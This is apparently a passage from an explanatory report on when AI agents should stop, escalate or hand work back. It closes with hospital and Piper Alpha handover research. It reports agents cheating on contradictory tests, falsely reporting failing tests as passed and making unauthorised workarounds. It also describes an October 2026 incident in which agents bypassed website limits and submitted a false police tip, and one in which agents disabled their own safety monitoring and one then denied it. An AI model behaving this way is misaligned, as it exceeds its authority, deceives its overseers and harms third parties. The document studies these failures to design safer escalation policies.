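Chen and colleagues collected 19,371 runs from eight models. When a persistent barrier blocked the task, agents had enough evidence to stop in 98.6 percent of runs. On average, they had it after about 7.5 steps and then made another 38.9 tool calls. Only 20.3 percent of runs ended within ten steps of getting that evidence, and 34.0 percent used up their budget.

Agents did even worse when the bug was already absent. They reported its absence and left the code unchanged in only 10.7 percent of runs. As with the contradictory requirements in AgentAbstain, no error message signals the problem.

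The researchers repeated every run with a tool for escalating to a human and an instruction to use it for lasting faults that the agent couldn't fix. Calling the tool ends the run and files a ticket, though about a quarter of the tickets left out something the recipient would need. Agents took as long as before to collect sufficient evidence, but then made only 17.5 further calls. The share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7 percent. Some blocked agents also attempted unauthorised workarounds, always after they had sufficient evidence. The tool cut the share of runs with such an attempt from 3.89 to 0.68 percent.

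The effect differed greatly between models.

| Model | Calls after sufficient evidence, without the tool | Reduction with the tool | Runs that hit the limit, without the tool | Runs that hit the limit, with the tool | Runs that escalated, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 30.4 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 45.0 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 30.4 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
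| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 42.4 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 4.2 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.9 | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 6.8 | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 8.9 | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |

Skill at fixing bugs doesn't explain these differences. When the environment worked, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 72 percent of the bugs and Qwen3-Coder 30B fixed 43 percent, yet both almost always stopped before the limit when they were blocked. Haiku 4.5 fixed 60 percent and hit the limit in nine out of ten blocked runs. Qwen3-Coder 30B stopped early because it nearly always submitted its work and marked it as unverified. ImpasseBench counts this as an acceptable ending, although nobody is asked to repair the environment.

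The tool also led to ten premature handoffs, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5. In each case, the workspace had failed twice and would have worked at the next attempt, but the agent handed over the task without having changed any code. Terra's success rate on the two temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 percent, though the rate across all eight models barely changed.

### Reminding an agent of what it has seen

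Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom used the tool, so Chen and colleagues added a reminder. A program outside the model reads each tool result and looks for telling combinations, such as a refused edit and a refused permission change on a file that another user owns. When it finds one, it adds a message that lists these results and prompts the agent to consider what work is still possible. The message includes a partly completed ticket, which the agent can ignore.

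In this experiment, when an agent escalated, a script repaired the environment and the agent continued with its remaining steps. The researchers paired each of 102 new bugs with each of five persistent barriers, which gave 510 blocked runs with the reminder and 510 without. The reminder raised the escalation rate from 16.3 to 42.5 percent and the share of runs that ended in a working repair from 7.6 to 21.8 percent.

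Those percentages correspond to 39 repairs without the reminder and 111 with it. The reminder also raised the number of times the script restored the environment from 83 to 217, and about half of the restored runs ended in a repair in both cases. The improvement therefore came because agents asked for help more often, with almost two extra requests for each extra repair. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the people answering the requests. In a real company, they would be slower than a script and might refuse.

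More than half of the extra repairs came from a single fault, source code that the agent could read but not edit. The reminder did nothing for lost workspaces, because the researchers had decided that repeated connection errors alone aren't enough to tell whether a failure is lasting or temporary. The reminder also never appeared in runs where nothing was broken, which is reassuring about false alarms, but the experiment covered only one model.

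### When only cheating can pass the tests

A blocked agent in ImpasseBench usually can't finish however long it tries. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied tasks that an agent can appear to finish only by cheating. They changed the tests for existing programming problems to contradict the written specification. For example, if the specification implies that a function should return 4, the changed test might require 5, or one test might require 4 and another 5. In the main experiments, they told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. An agent can pass only by breaking these instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating rate.

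About three quarters of the tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs with tests for each repair. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated in 54 percent of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50 percent and o3 in 49 percent. GPT-5's rate was 76 percent when one test had the wrong expected value, but only 2.9 percent when the researchers made the same kind of change to short, self-contained problems. These rates are approximate because the changes broke some of the SWE-bench test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 tasks with a wrong value and 66 of 348 with a contradiction for this reason.

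In the standard setup, an agent that stopped and explained the problem received the test failures again and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a small loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models therefore seems to have depended on being unable to end the run. This can't be the explanation in ImpasseBench, where agents could always submit unverified work.

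Stricter instructions also reduced cheating. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under the strictest ones.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found similar sensitivity in newer models. They gave agents 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification, and told them that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. In 97 percent of the 467 runs with cheating, the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning.

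Ozer and Nti then added one sentence that gave the specification priority over the tests and made it acceptable to report a conflict. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 runs with this sentence, although the two Claude models presumably wouldn't have cheated anyway. The original instructions had conflicted, and the added sentence made clear which to follow.

Clearer instructions help less when an agent can finish honestly but a shortcut scores better. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classed 57.1 percent of final solutions as cheating. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

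The trend across models is unclear. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating generally increased from one release to the next, then dropped with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But *CheatBench* (2026), which covers more kinds of work, found that current frontier models cheat often.

### Why guessing pays

One explanation is that developers score models in a way that makes stopping score worse than carrying on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this argument about factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by declining. To maximize its score, it should therefore guess, however unsure it is.

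Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 64 on average if it guesses and 60 if it admits what it doesn't know. A company choosing between two such models by score would pick the one that guesses, even though it gets 36 answers wrong on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating this in the instructions. Answering then earns, on average,

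p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 75 percent, a mistake loses 3 points, so the model that guesses scores −44 on average, and the one that declines still scores 60.

This is the cost rule in another form. Declining scores 1 point less than a right answer and a mistake scores 4 points less, so the confidence threshold for answering is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent. With ordinary scoring, declining and making a mistake both score 1 point less than a right answer, so the threshold is zero.

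Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, one of the nine, an agent that reports it can't fix a bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken repair. If extra steps aren't penalized, carrying on can raise an agent's score but can't lower it.

The argument is weaker for impossible tasks, where carrying on and stopping both score zero, so the scoring favors neither. An agent might still persist if it had acquired the habit on hard but solvable tasks, where long effort raises the score. ImpossibleBench differs because cheating on its tasks earns the point.

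### Does training create the habit?

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards finished tasks, but they didn't train any models to test this. *Bench2Robust* (2026) has an example of such a reward for agents that use tools. A completed task earns up to 1 point and, unless the agent keeps repeating itself, at least 0.3 however long it takes. An unfinished task earns at most 0.3, and correctly declining earns no bonus. An agent that escalates a task it could have solved loses the reward for completing it.

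The best evidence that rewards matter comes from smaller models working on maths problems. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. This training could make a model decline unanswerable problems over 80 percent less often.

The researchers then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining to answer them. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85 percent of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8 percent after standard training. Its accuracy on ordinary school problems fell from 90 to 85 percent. The smallest model hardly learned to decline.

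In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) changed the reward. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and earned 1 point for a correct solution, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. By the formula above, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is over 50 percent.

A model that never declines can't learn much from a reward for declining, so Guan and colleagues also rewrote failed attempts as refusals and added them to the training. The share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining fell from 65.5 to 7.0 percent for one model and from 78.6 to 1.0 percent for a larger one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy.

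In these experiments, changing the training changed the behaviour, which is good evidence that rewards can create or remove the habit of answering regardless. Rewards may also be what keeps a large coding agent working for 40 steps too many, but that is still conjecture. Developers presumably reward all eight of the ImpasseBench models for finishing tasks, yet the share of blocked runs that hit the limit ranged from zero to 90 percent. Some developers may also have trained their models to stop, but the benchmark can't show whether they did.

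Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a cause inside the model. They had models write short stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of story to measure how badly a task was going. In Qwen3.6-27B, this measure rose over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible coding task, and fell afterwards.

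The researchers then subtracted some of this signal while the model worked. On one impossible task, its cheating rate fell from 97 to 39 percent. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it didn't stop any sooner. When it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest repairs until it ran out of attempts. When the researchers subtracted twice as much, cheating disappeared, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

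The signal is at most part of the explanation. The researchers changed it by about ten times as much as it naturally rose before cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs with cheating.

### When carrying on is right

An agent that stops at the first sign of trouble would also fail many tasks it could have finished. ImpasseBench classes a missing software library as a persistent barrier, which means the agent needs outside help to get past it. But in the experiment with reminders, no agent escalated because of a missing library. Agents still fixed 46 of 100 bugs without the reminder and 48 with it, which is close to their success rate with nothing broken, presumably because an agent can often correct code that it can't run. Missing libraries accounted for only 6 percent of the blocked runs in the main experiment, so they hardly change the overall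 figures.

The temporary faults also show the value of trying again. In 24 runs by GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K2.5, the first sign of the workspace failure was a failed edit. The agent escalated in ten of these runs and fixed nothing. It carried on in the other 14, and its repair passed the tests in eight of them. In ten of those 14 runs, the agent never used the editing tool again and changed the code through the command line instead.

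A small change to the cost rule gives a limit on how long to keep trying. Let r be the cost of one more attempt and s the chance that it solves the problem. If the agent tries once more and asks only if that fails, the cost is r + (1 − s) × c_l on average, where c_l is again the cost of a person's time. Asking now costs c_l. Another attempt is therefore worthwhile when

s > r/c_l

If an attempt costs 5p in computing and a question costs £5 of someone's time, a 1 percent chance of success is enough to justify trying first. With costs like these, an agent should try almost anything harmless before it interrupts a person. The rule doesn't cover attempts that could do damage or exceed the agent's authority, and any delay an attempt causes raises the chance of success it needs.

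The chance of success drops quickly when an agent repeats something that has already failed. After permanently losing its workspace, Kimi K2.5 made an average of about 70 more calls per run, and 79 percent of them were exact repeats. Software that blocked repeated calls would have caught most of these, but it would have done little about Haiku 4.5, which made slightly more calls in the same situation and repeated only 6 percent of them.

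## Who decides what an agent must hand back, however confident it is?

An agent that weighs the downsides of trying again against those of asking a question is still deciding for itself when to ask. An escalation policy takes some of those decisions away from the agent through written rules, each with a trigger, such as a payment above £10,000. When a trigger applies, the agent must pass the decision to a person, however confident it is.

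Under the cost rule, an agent that is wrongly 99.99 percent sure that Harlow's new bank account is genuine would pay the invoice. A rule that sends every changed bank account to a person would stop the payment, because it applies however confident the agent is.

### What each trigger catches and misses

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Cases the agent recognises as doubtful, such as a smudged total | Confident mistakes |
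| Irreversible act | Transfers and deletions, even when the agent is sure | Reversible steps that lead to a later loss, such as overwriting a supplier's bank details |
| Spending limit | Any single large payment | Many small ones |
| Repeated failure | An agent going round in circles | A wrong action that works first time |
| Request for a person | Customers who no longer want to deal with the agent | Customers who give up without asking |
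| Safety topic | Reports of injury, threats of self-harm | Dangers described in unexpected words |

A spending limit is the easiest rule to enforce, because software only has to compare two numbers. But an agent with a £10,000 limit per invoice can pay ten invoices of £9,000 without asking anyone, and a fraudster who knows the limit will ask for £9,900. A limit on the weekly total helps with the first problem but not the second.

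A rule that an agent must ask before any irreversible act tends to be too broad. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, lists side effects that an agent should keep to a minimum, including buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and even generating text, which uses up the user's time and money (OpenAI, 2025). An agent that asked before all of these would get little done, so a usable rule also has to specify how much potential harm requires asking.

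A rule that an agent must hand a task back after repeated failure depends on what counts as a repeat. Counting identical calls would miss an agent that keeps varying its attempts, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in ImpasseBench, but counting failed attempts at the same goal might catch it.

A list of danger words would flag a customer who writes that a chair is killing her back, but miss one who writes that her son has swallowed a plastic cap from the chair leg. A language model would probably spot safety topics better, but the rule would then depend on a model's judgement again.

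### Combining the rules

The simplest policy is to escalate if any trigger applies. The cost rule then becomes one trigger among several:

escalate if (any fixed rule applies) or p < 1 − c_l/c_w

Each added trigger catches more harmful tasks but also interrupts more routine ones. Suppose a company has six triggers, each of which fires needlessly on 3 percent of routine tasks and catches half of the harmful ones. If the triggers work independently, the agent escalates 17 percent of routine tasks and misses 1.6 percent of harmful ones. If the agent escalates only when at least two triggers fire, needless escalations fall to about 1 percent, but it misses 11 percent of harmful tasks. Real triggers would catch fewer harmful tasks, because they tend to miss the same ones. For example, a small fraudulent payment that the agent is sure about gets past the spending limit, the confidence threshold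 and the failure counter.

Requiring two triggers before an agent hands a task back can make sense for limits on its competence, but not for limits on its authority. For example, an agent must not make a payment above its ceiling, even if nothing else looks wrong.

When two triggers apply, as with Harlow's invoice, each needs its own answer, so the program should check every rule and list all that apply instead of stopping at the first match.

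Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a working customer-service agent in which a language model chooses whether to answer, ask a clarifying question or hand the customer to a person. Ordinary program code sets the limits on that choice, including the rules for handoffs and a counter that ends repeated clarifying questions. The program gives the model most matching business rules as evidence rather than as required replies, because systems that return a rule's answer directly tend to react to unreliable data.

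After the launch, reviewers judged 89.5 percent of a sample of conversations accurate, compared with 79 percent for the older system, which only looked up answers. The two systems differ in many ways, so this doesn't show how much the handoff rules contributed.

### Transfer only when the request is out of reach

The agent in tau-bench, the simulated customer-service test, has a much shorter rule. It should transfer a customer to a person only when the request is outside what the agent is allowed to do.

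Because of the word "only", transferring a customer who wants a routine exchange breaks the rule, so a tester can count it as a mistake. Without that word, the rule would require a transfer for every request outside the agent's powers but wouldn't forbid any others, and an agent could comply by transferring everybody. The agent also can't justify a transfer by saying that the case was long or the customer was difficult.

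But a request can be "outside what the agent may do" either because only a colleague may grant it or because the company never grants it. Changing a non-refundable ticket is something the company never allows, so tau-bench expects the agent to refuse. An agent could easily read the rule differently and transfer the customer to someone who will also refuse. A clearer rule would be "transfer if a colleague may do this and you may not; refuse if nobody may".

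Under the rule, an agent has no grounds to transfer a customer to a person because it keeps failing at a task it is permitted to do, such as processing an exchange. A customer's request for a person isn't grounds either, though a real company may have to honor that request, since some laws now give customers a right to reach a person.

An agent also has to recognize what it can't do. Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested usually carried on with tau-bench tasks after losing tools they needed. Such models would make few needless transfers but miss most of the necessary ones.

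### When nobody answers

A policy also has to cover what happens after the agent asks. In CHAP, a draft protocol for shared work between people and agents, Shahid and colleagues want a deliberate abstention to be distinguishable from silence, a crash or a low-confidence answer. An agent that reaches the limit of its authority may be entirely sure of the answer, so the person who picks up the case needs to know that the agent stopped because it lacked permission.

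CHAP's log can also help a company improve its policy. When a person edits an agent's draft, CHAP can record exactly what changed and why. If people keep correcting the agent on one kind of case, the company should probably add a trigger for it. If they always approve another kind unchanged, the company might drop that trigger, although the log would look the same if people were approving requests without reading them. CHAP also has a shadow mode for testing a new agent before its output affects anything, and a company could use it to count how often each trigger fires. The protocol is still at version 0.2, and Shahid and colleagues advise anyone who needs firm stability guarantees to wait for version 1.0.

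If no answer comes, the agent can wait, take the safest option or stop. The default answers in CHAP's clarifying questions suit small matters, such as which folder an invoice belongs in. In an approval request, any default other than "no" is dangerous, because a payment could be approved only because the manager was on holiday and didn't reply.

Waiting is fine as long as nothing gets worse in the meantime. OpenAI's 2025 text put a timer on every grant of autonomy, and when it ran out the agent had to stop until someone confirmed a new grant. But stopping isn't always safest. An agent that has cancelled a traveller's flight and can't get an answer about the replacement may do better to reserve a refundable seat, if it has permission.

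In Harlow's case, stopping is clearly better than paying, because a £50 late fee is small compared with the risk of losing £18,400. Asking someone else before Friday would be better still, so a policy should name a second recipient for every kind of question.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies add their own policies to the guidance from the model's developer. OpenAI's 2025 guidance required an agent and its user to share a clear understanding of which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks the agent to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks the user whether these are right.

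The agent then had to stay within that scope, even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest. If it couldn't finish within the scope, it had to tell the user and ask for approval. Any agents it delegated to had to work within the same limits. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users would confirm trivial actions out of habit.

The same text ranked instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text that an agent finds in a web page or a tool's output has no authority unless someone higher up grants it. So the agent can treat the note on Harlow's invoice about a new bank as evidence that the account may have changed, but not as an instruction to use the new one.

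OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Three of the differences bear on escalation:

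- A new section asks the model to accept oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that oversight isn't working. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the model should not bypass monitoring.
- The model should not get round a restriction by delegating the act or doing it indirectly.
- The rule about limiting side effects moved from the top level, which nobody can override, to a level where users can explicitly override it.

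Mowshowitz regrets the third change, though he reports that it made no practical difference according to the Claude model he consulted. Still, the change suggests that a company should write its own limits on side effects rather than rely on OpenAI's.

Under the new text, a model can also raise a consequence the person may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have already made. An agent makes this mistake when it skips a question because it is sure the manager would say yes.

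Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the kind of agent the company wants Claude to be. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the difference. He also criticises many of OpenAI's new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

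Neither approach guarantees the behaviour it describes. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s on its own compliance tests. Older models scored lower, partly because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained them, but the later models still depart from the guidance in a good many cases.

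### The incidents of October 2026

That month, both companies published examples of agents failing to stop at a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits on its own tools. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

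An agent's action can have minimal impact overall and still cause trouble for someone. According to Fortune and The Business Times, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that two OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be a benign form of over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

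The reports don't show how common such behaviour is, because they don't count the occasions on which an agent met a restriction and stopped. They do show that an escalation policy needs to be explicit about refusals and permission. To an agent trying to finish a task, a website's refusal looks much like a technical fault, and trying another route is often the right response to a fault. The policy should therefore tell the agent to treat a refusal as a limit on its authority. It should also require a person to name the particular act they are permitting, since an agent can read "get this working by tonight" as permission for almost anything.

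Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations rather than relying on better instructions alone. This prevents an agent from misjudging whether to use the live web, but it also rules out any task that needs it.

### A policy for the furniture maker

The furniture maker could give its accounts agent these rules:

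1. Pay an invoice without asking only if it matches an order and a delivery note, the bank account is the one in the supplier's record, and your payments to that supplier this week, including this one, total no more than £10,000.
2. If the bank account differs from the record, don't pay and don't change the record. Ask the finance manager to ring the supplier on the number already on file. Nothing in an email or invoice can replace that call.
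3. If the payment would exceed the limit, prepare it and ask someone with authority for the full sum to approve it. Never split a payment to stay under the limit.
4. If rules 2 and 3 both apply, report both. Approval of the sum doesn't settle the account.
5. If a system refuses an action for lack of permission, don't look for another route. If it fails for a technical reason, try up to three times, after checking that the earlier attempt didn't go through.
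6. If a supplier asks for a person, pass the message to the finance manager the same day.
7. If nobody has answered a day before the deadline, ask the deputy manager. If the deadline passes, leave the invoice unpaid and tell the clerk.
8. An instruction to pay by a certain date doesn't change any of these rules.
9. Otherwise, hand an invoice over only when your chance of being right is below the threshold for its value.

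Harlow's invoice triggers rules 2 and 3, so the agent prepares the transfer, asks for the phone call and requests approval for £18,400. A fraudulent invoice for £9,900 with a new account would be under the spending limit but still trigger rule 2. Rule 9 lets the agent handle the £40 sandpaper invoice itself, and the word "only" in that rule serves the same purpose as it does in tau-bench.

Rule 2 costs little. Suppose the company receives 200 invoices a month, four of them with new bank details, and each call takes ten minutes of the manager's time, or £5. The calls cost £20 a month. Preventing one loss the size of Harlow's invoice would pay for more than 76 years of calls.

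The policy still has gaps. If somebody put a fraudster's account number into Harlow's record last month, the next invoice with that number matches the record, and the agent pays it.

### Fixed rules or trained judgement

The payment system can enforce several of these rules without the agent's cooperation. It can require a person to release any transfer that is over the limit or goes to an account not in the records, and the company can deny the agent permission to edit those records. These controls work even if the agent is badly calibrated or has misread its instructions. Rule 5 is harder to enforce because the agent has to recognise what kind of refusal it has met.

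Written instructions are weaker than software controls, but they can still help. One added sentence stopped the cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's trained model followed the cost rule reliably only when the prompt included the model's accuracy. Both results are reasons to write down what the company already knows, such as its limits and the agent's measured error rates.

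No list of rules covers everything, though. Suppose a varnish supplier attaches a note to an ordinary £300 invoice, asking customers to stop using the last batch because it can catch fire. The account is right, the sum is small and nobody has asked to speak to a person. An agent that only followed the nine rules would pay the invoice and file the note, but one with good judgement would also alert the workshop.

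It is much safer to let an agent use its judgement to add escalations than to skip them. If the company lets its agent escalate for reasons the policy doesn't list, but never lets it waive a listed rule, an agent with poor judgement may waste people's time with needless alerts, but it can't decide to pay £18,400 to an account nobody has checked.

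## What have hospitals and shift crews learned about handing over work?

An escalation rule can send Harlow's invoice to the finance manager, but the manager may still approve it if the agent's note leaves out the changed bank account. Hospitals and industrial sites have studied this problem for decades, because their staff constantly take over unfinished work from colleagues whose shifts are ending. Many of them call this a "handover" instead of a "handoff".

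### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates out of natural gas. On July 6, 1988, pump A was out of service for maintenance. Under a separate work permit, a crew had also removed its pressure relief valve and loosely fitted a metal plate over the opening. They hadn't finished by the end of the shift, so their supervisor suspended the permit until the next day and returned it without telling the operators.

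The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarises the public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, reports that the crews discussed the pump at the shift change but not the valve. Neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve.

At about 9:45 that evening, pump B stopped and wouldn't restart. Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha* that the night shift knew the planned work on pump A hadn't started, so considering it was reasonable. The missing valve belonged about 8 metres above the pump, out of sight of anyone starting it. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, filed by trade instead of by location. The inquiry into the disaster, which killed 167 people, concluded that the operators most likely restarted pump A and that condensate leaked from the loose plate and exploded.

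*Shift handover*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the failure to pass on information at the shift change as one of many factors that the Cullen report identified in the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. Other factors made the fire deadlier. For example, the fire pumps were on manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach them. The energy secretary told Parliament that the underlying causes Cullen identified were failures of communication and weak management control (Hansard, 1990). A fatal accident on the platform ten months earlier had already exposed faults in the permits and handovers.

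What the night shift knew about pump A was true. It was also incomplete, and nothing about it suggested a question about a valve.

### Why people don't notice what is missing

People who know a job well find it hard to judge how much of it a newcomer has understood. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) interviewed trainee pediatricians in Chicago and asked those going off duty to predict what information their on-call colleagues would report as important. The trainees overestimated how well they had communicated. Keysar, one of the researchers, says in UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* that people generally struggle to gauge how well others understand them.

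The person taking over can ask about something unclear, but has no reason to ask about something that was never mentioned. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a man in Tampa who had the wrong leg amputated in 1995. A clerk had entered the wrong leg for the surgery, and one nurse handed over to the next without mentioning the error. On some hospital wards, the incoming nurses can't ask questions at all, because the outgoing nurses record their updates on tape and the next shift listens after they have finished.

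A handover also passes on the giver's view of the problem, which may be wrong. *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes* compared neutral handovers with ones that contained biased language about the patient. Clinicians named something biased as a key point after 53 percent of the biased handovers and 14 percent of the neutral ones. Those who did so recalled the medical facts less accurately than those who did not, at 85 percent compared with 93 percent. The difference in recall is weaker evidence of harm, since people who remember fewer facts may fall back on impressions.

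It is less clear how often an inherited view leads to a wrong diagnosis. In the small study *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, the framing of a case affected whether clinicians identified a particular diagnosis. But *The impact of the framing effect on performance in a simulated emergency*, a randomised experiment, found that the framing of a handover made no difference to how quickly doctors reached the correct diagnosis. Perhaps doctors soon abandon a misleading first account when they can see the patient getting worse.

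### SBAR and I-PASS

Hospitals try to prevent these failures by giving handovers a fixed structure. One such structure, SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation), suits a call about one urgent problem. Suppose a nurse phones a doctor about a patient who is suddenly short of breath. The nurse states that situation first, so the doctor knows at once what the call is about. The background is the relevant history, such as a hip operation two days ago. In the assessment, the nurse says what might be wrong, perhaps a blood clot in the lung, so the doctor doesn't have to guess why the nurse is worried. The recommendation is what the nurse wants to happen, such as "please come now". Without it, the doctor might take the call as an update and go back to other work.

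I-PASS is for handing over a whole list of patients at the end of a shift. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, Amy Starmer and her team developed it in 2011.

| Element | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | To show whom to watch most closely |
| Patient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the current assessment and plan | To help the next doctor make sense of new developments |
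| Action list | Tasks for the coming shift, or a statement that there are none | To keep unfinished work from lapsing |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do if it does | To pass on what the outgoing doctor would have done |
| Synthesis by the receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points | To reveal misunderstandings while both doctors are present |

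An explicit "nothing to do" is useful because a blank is ambiguous. On Piper Alpha, the night shift could not tell from the silence about the valve whether it was in place or somebody had forgotten to mention it. But an action list can include only what the person handing over knows. The supervisor hadn't told the outgoing operators that the valve job was unfinished, so they might have completed the form in full and still left the job off.

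I-PASS also does little to correct a mistaken view of the problem. It opens with the giver's judgement of how sick the patient is, before the receiver has heard any facts, and the receiver can repeat a mistaken judgement word for word without noticing the error.

### Fewer errors at nine hospitals

The main evidence for I-PASS comes from Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. They studied children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, they measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and measured errors for another six. Research nurses searched the records of all 10,740 admissions and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each suspected incident without knowing which period it came from.

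| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23 percent, and preventable adverse events, meaning harm caused by errors in medical care, fell by 30 percent. If the programme caused the whole decline, it prevented one such event for about every 70 admissions. Handovers took hardly any longer, and the doctors spent as much time with patients as before.

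The improvement varied by type of error. Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, but medication errors, which made up nearly half of the total, fell only from 12.0 to 11.1, which could be due to chance. This difference seems plausible, since a better handover can pass on a doubt about a diagnosis but won't stop somebody from typing the wrong dose. The largest drop, from 4.3 to 2.0, is hard to interpret because it was in a mixed category of "other and multifactorial" errors.

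### What a before-and-after study can't show

Starmer and colleagues compared each hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the number of nurses or the prescribing software, could have affected the results. Trainees gain experience as the year goes on, but the researchers ruled this out as an explanation by measuring at the same time of year in both periods. They also started the programme in three waves, so a single outside event is an unlikely explanation.

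They also point out that non-preventable adverse events, which better handovers shouldn't affect, stayed about the same. This is some evidence that the nurses weren't just finding fewer incidents of every kind. But there were only about 165 such events before the programme and 146 after it, so a modest decline could have been missed. The nurses also knew which period they were in. If they searched less carefully after the programme, the two doctors couldn't have corrected for it, because the doctors judged only the incidents the nurses found.

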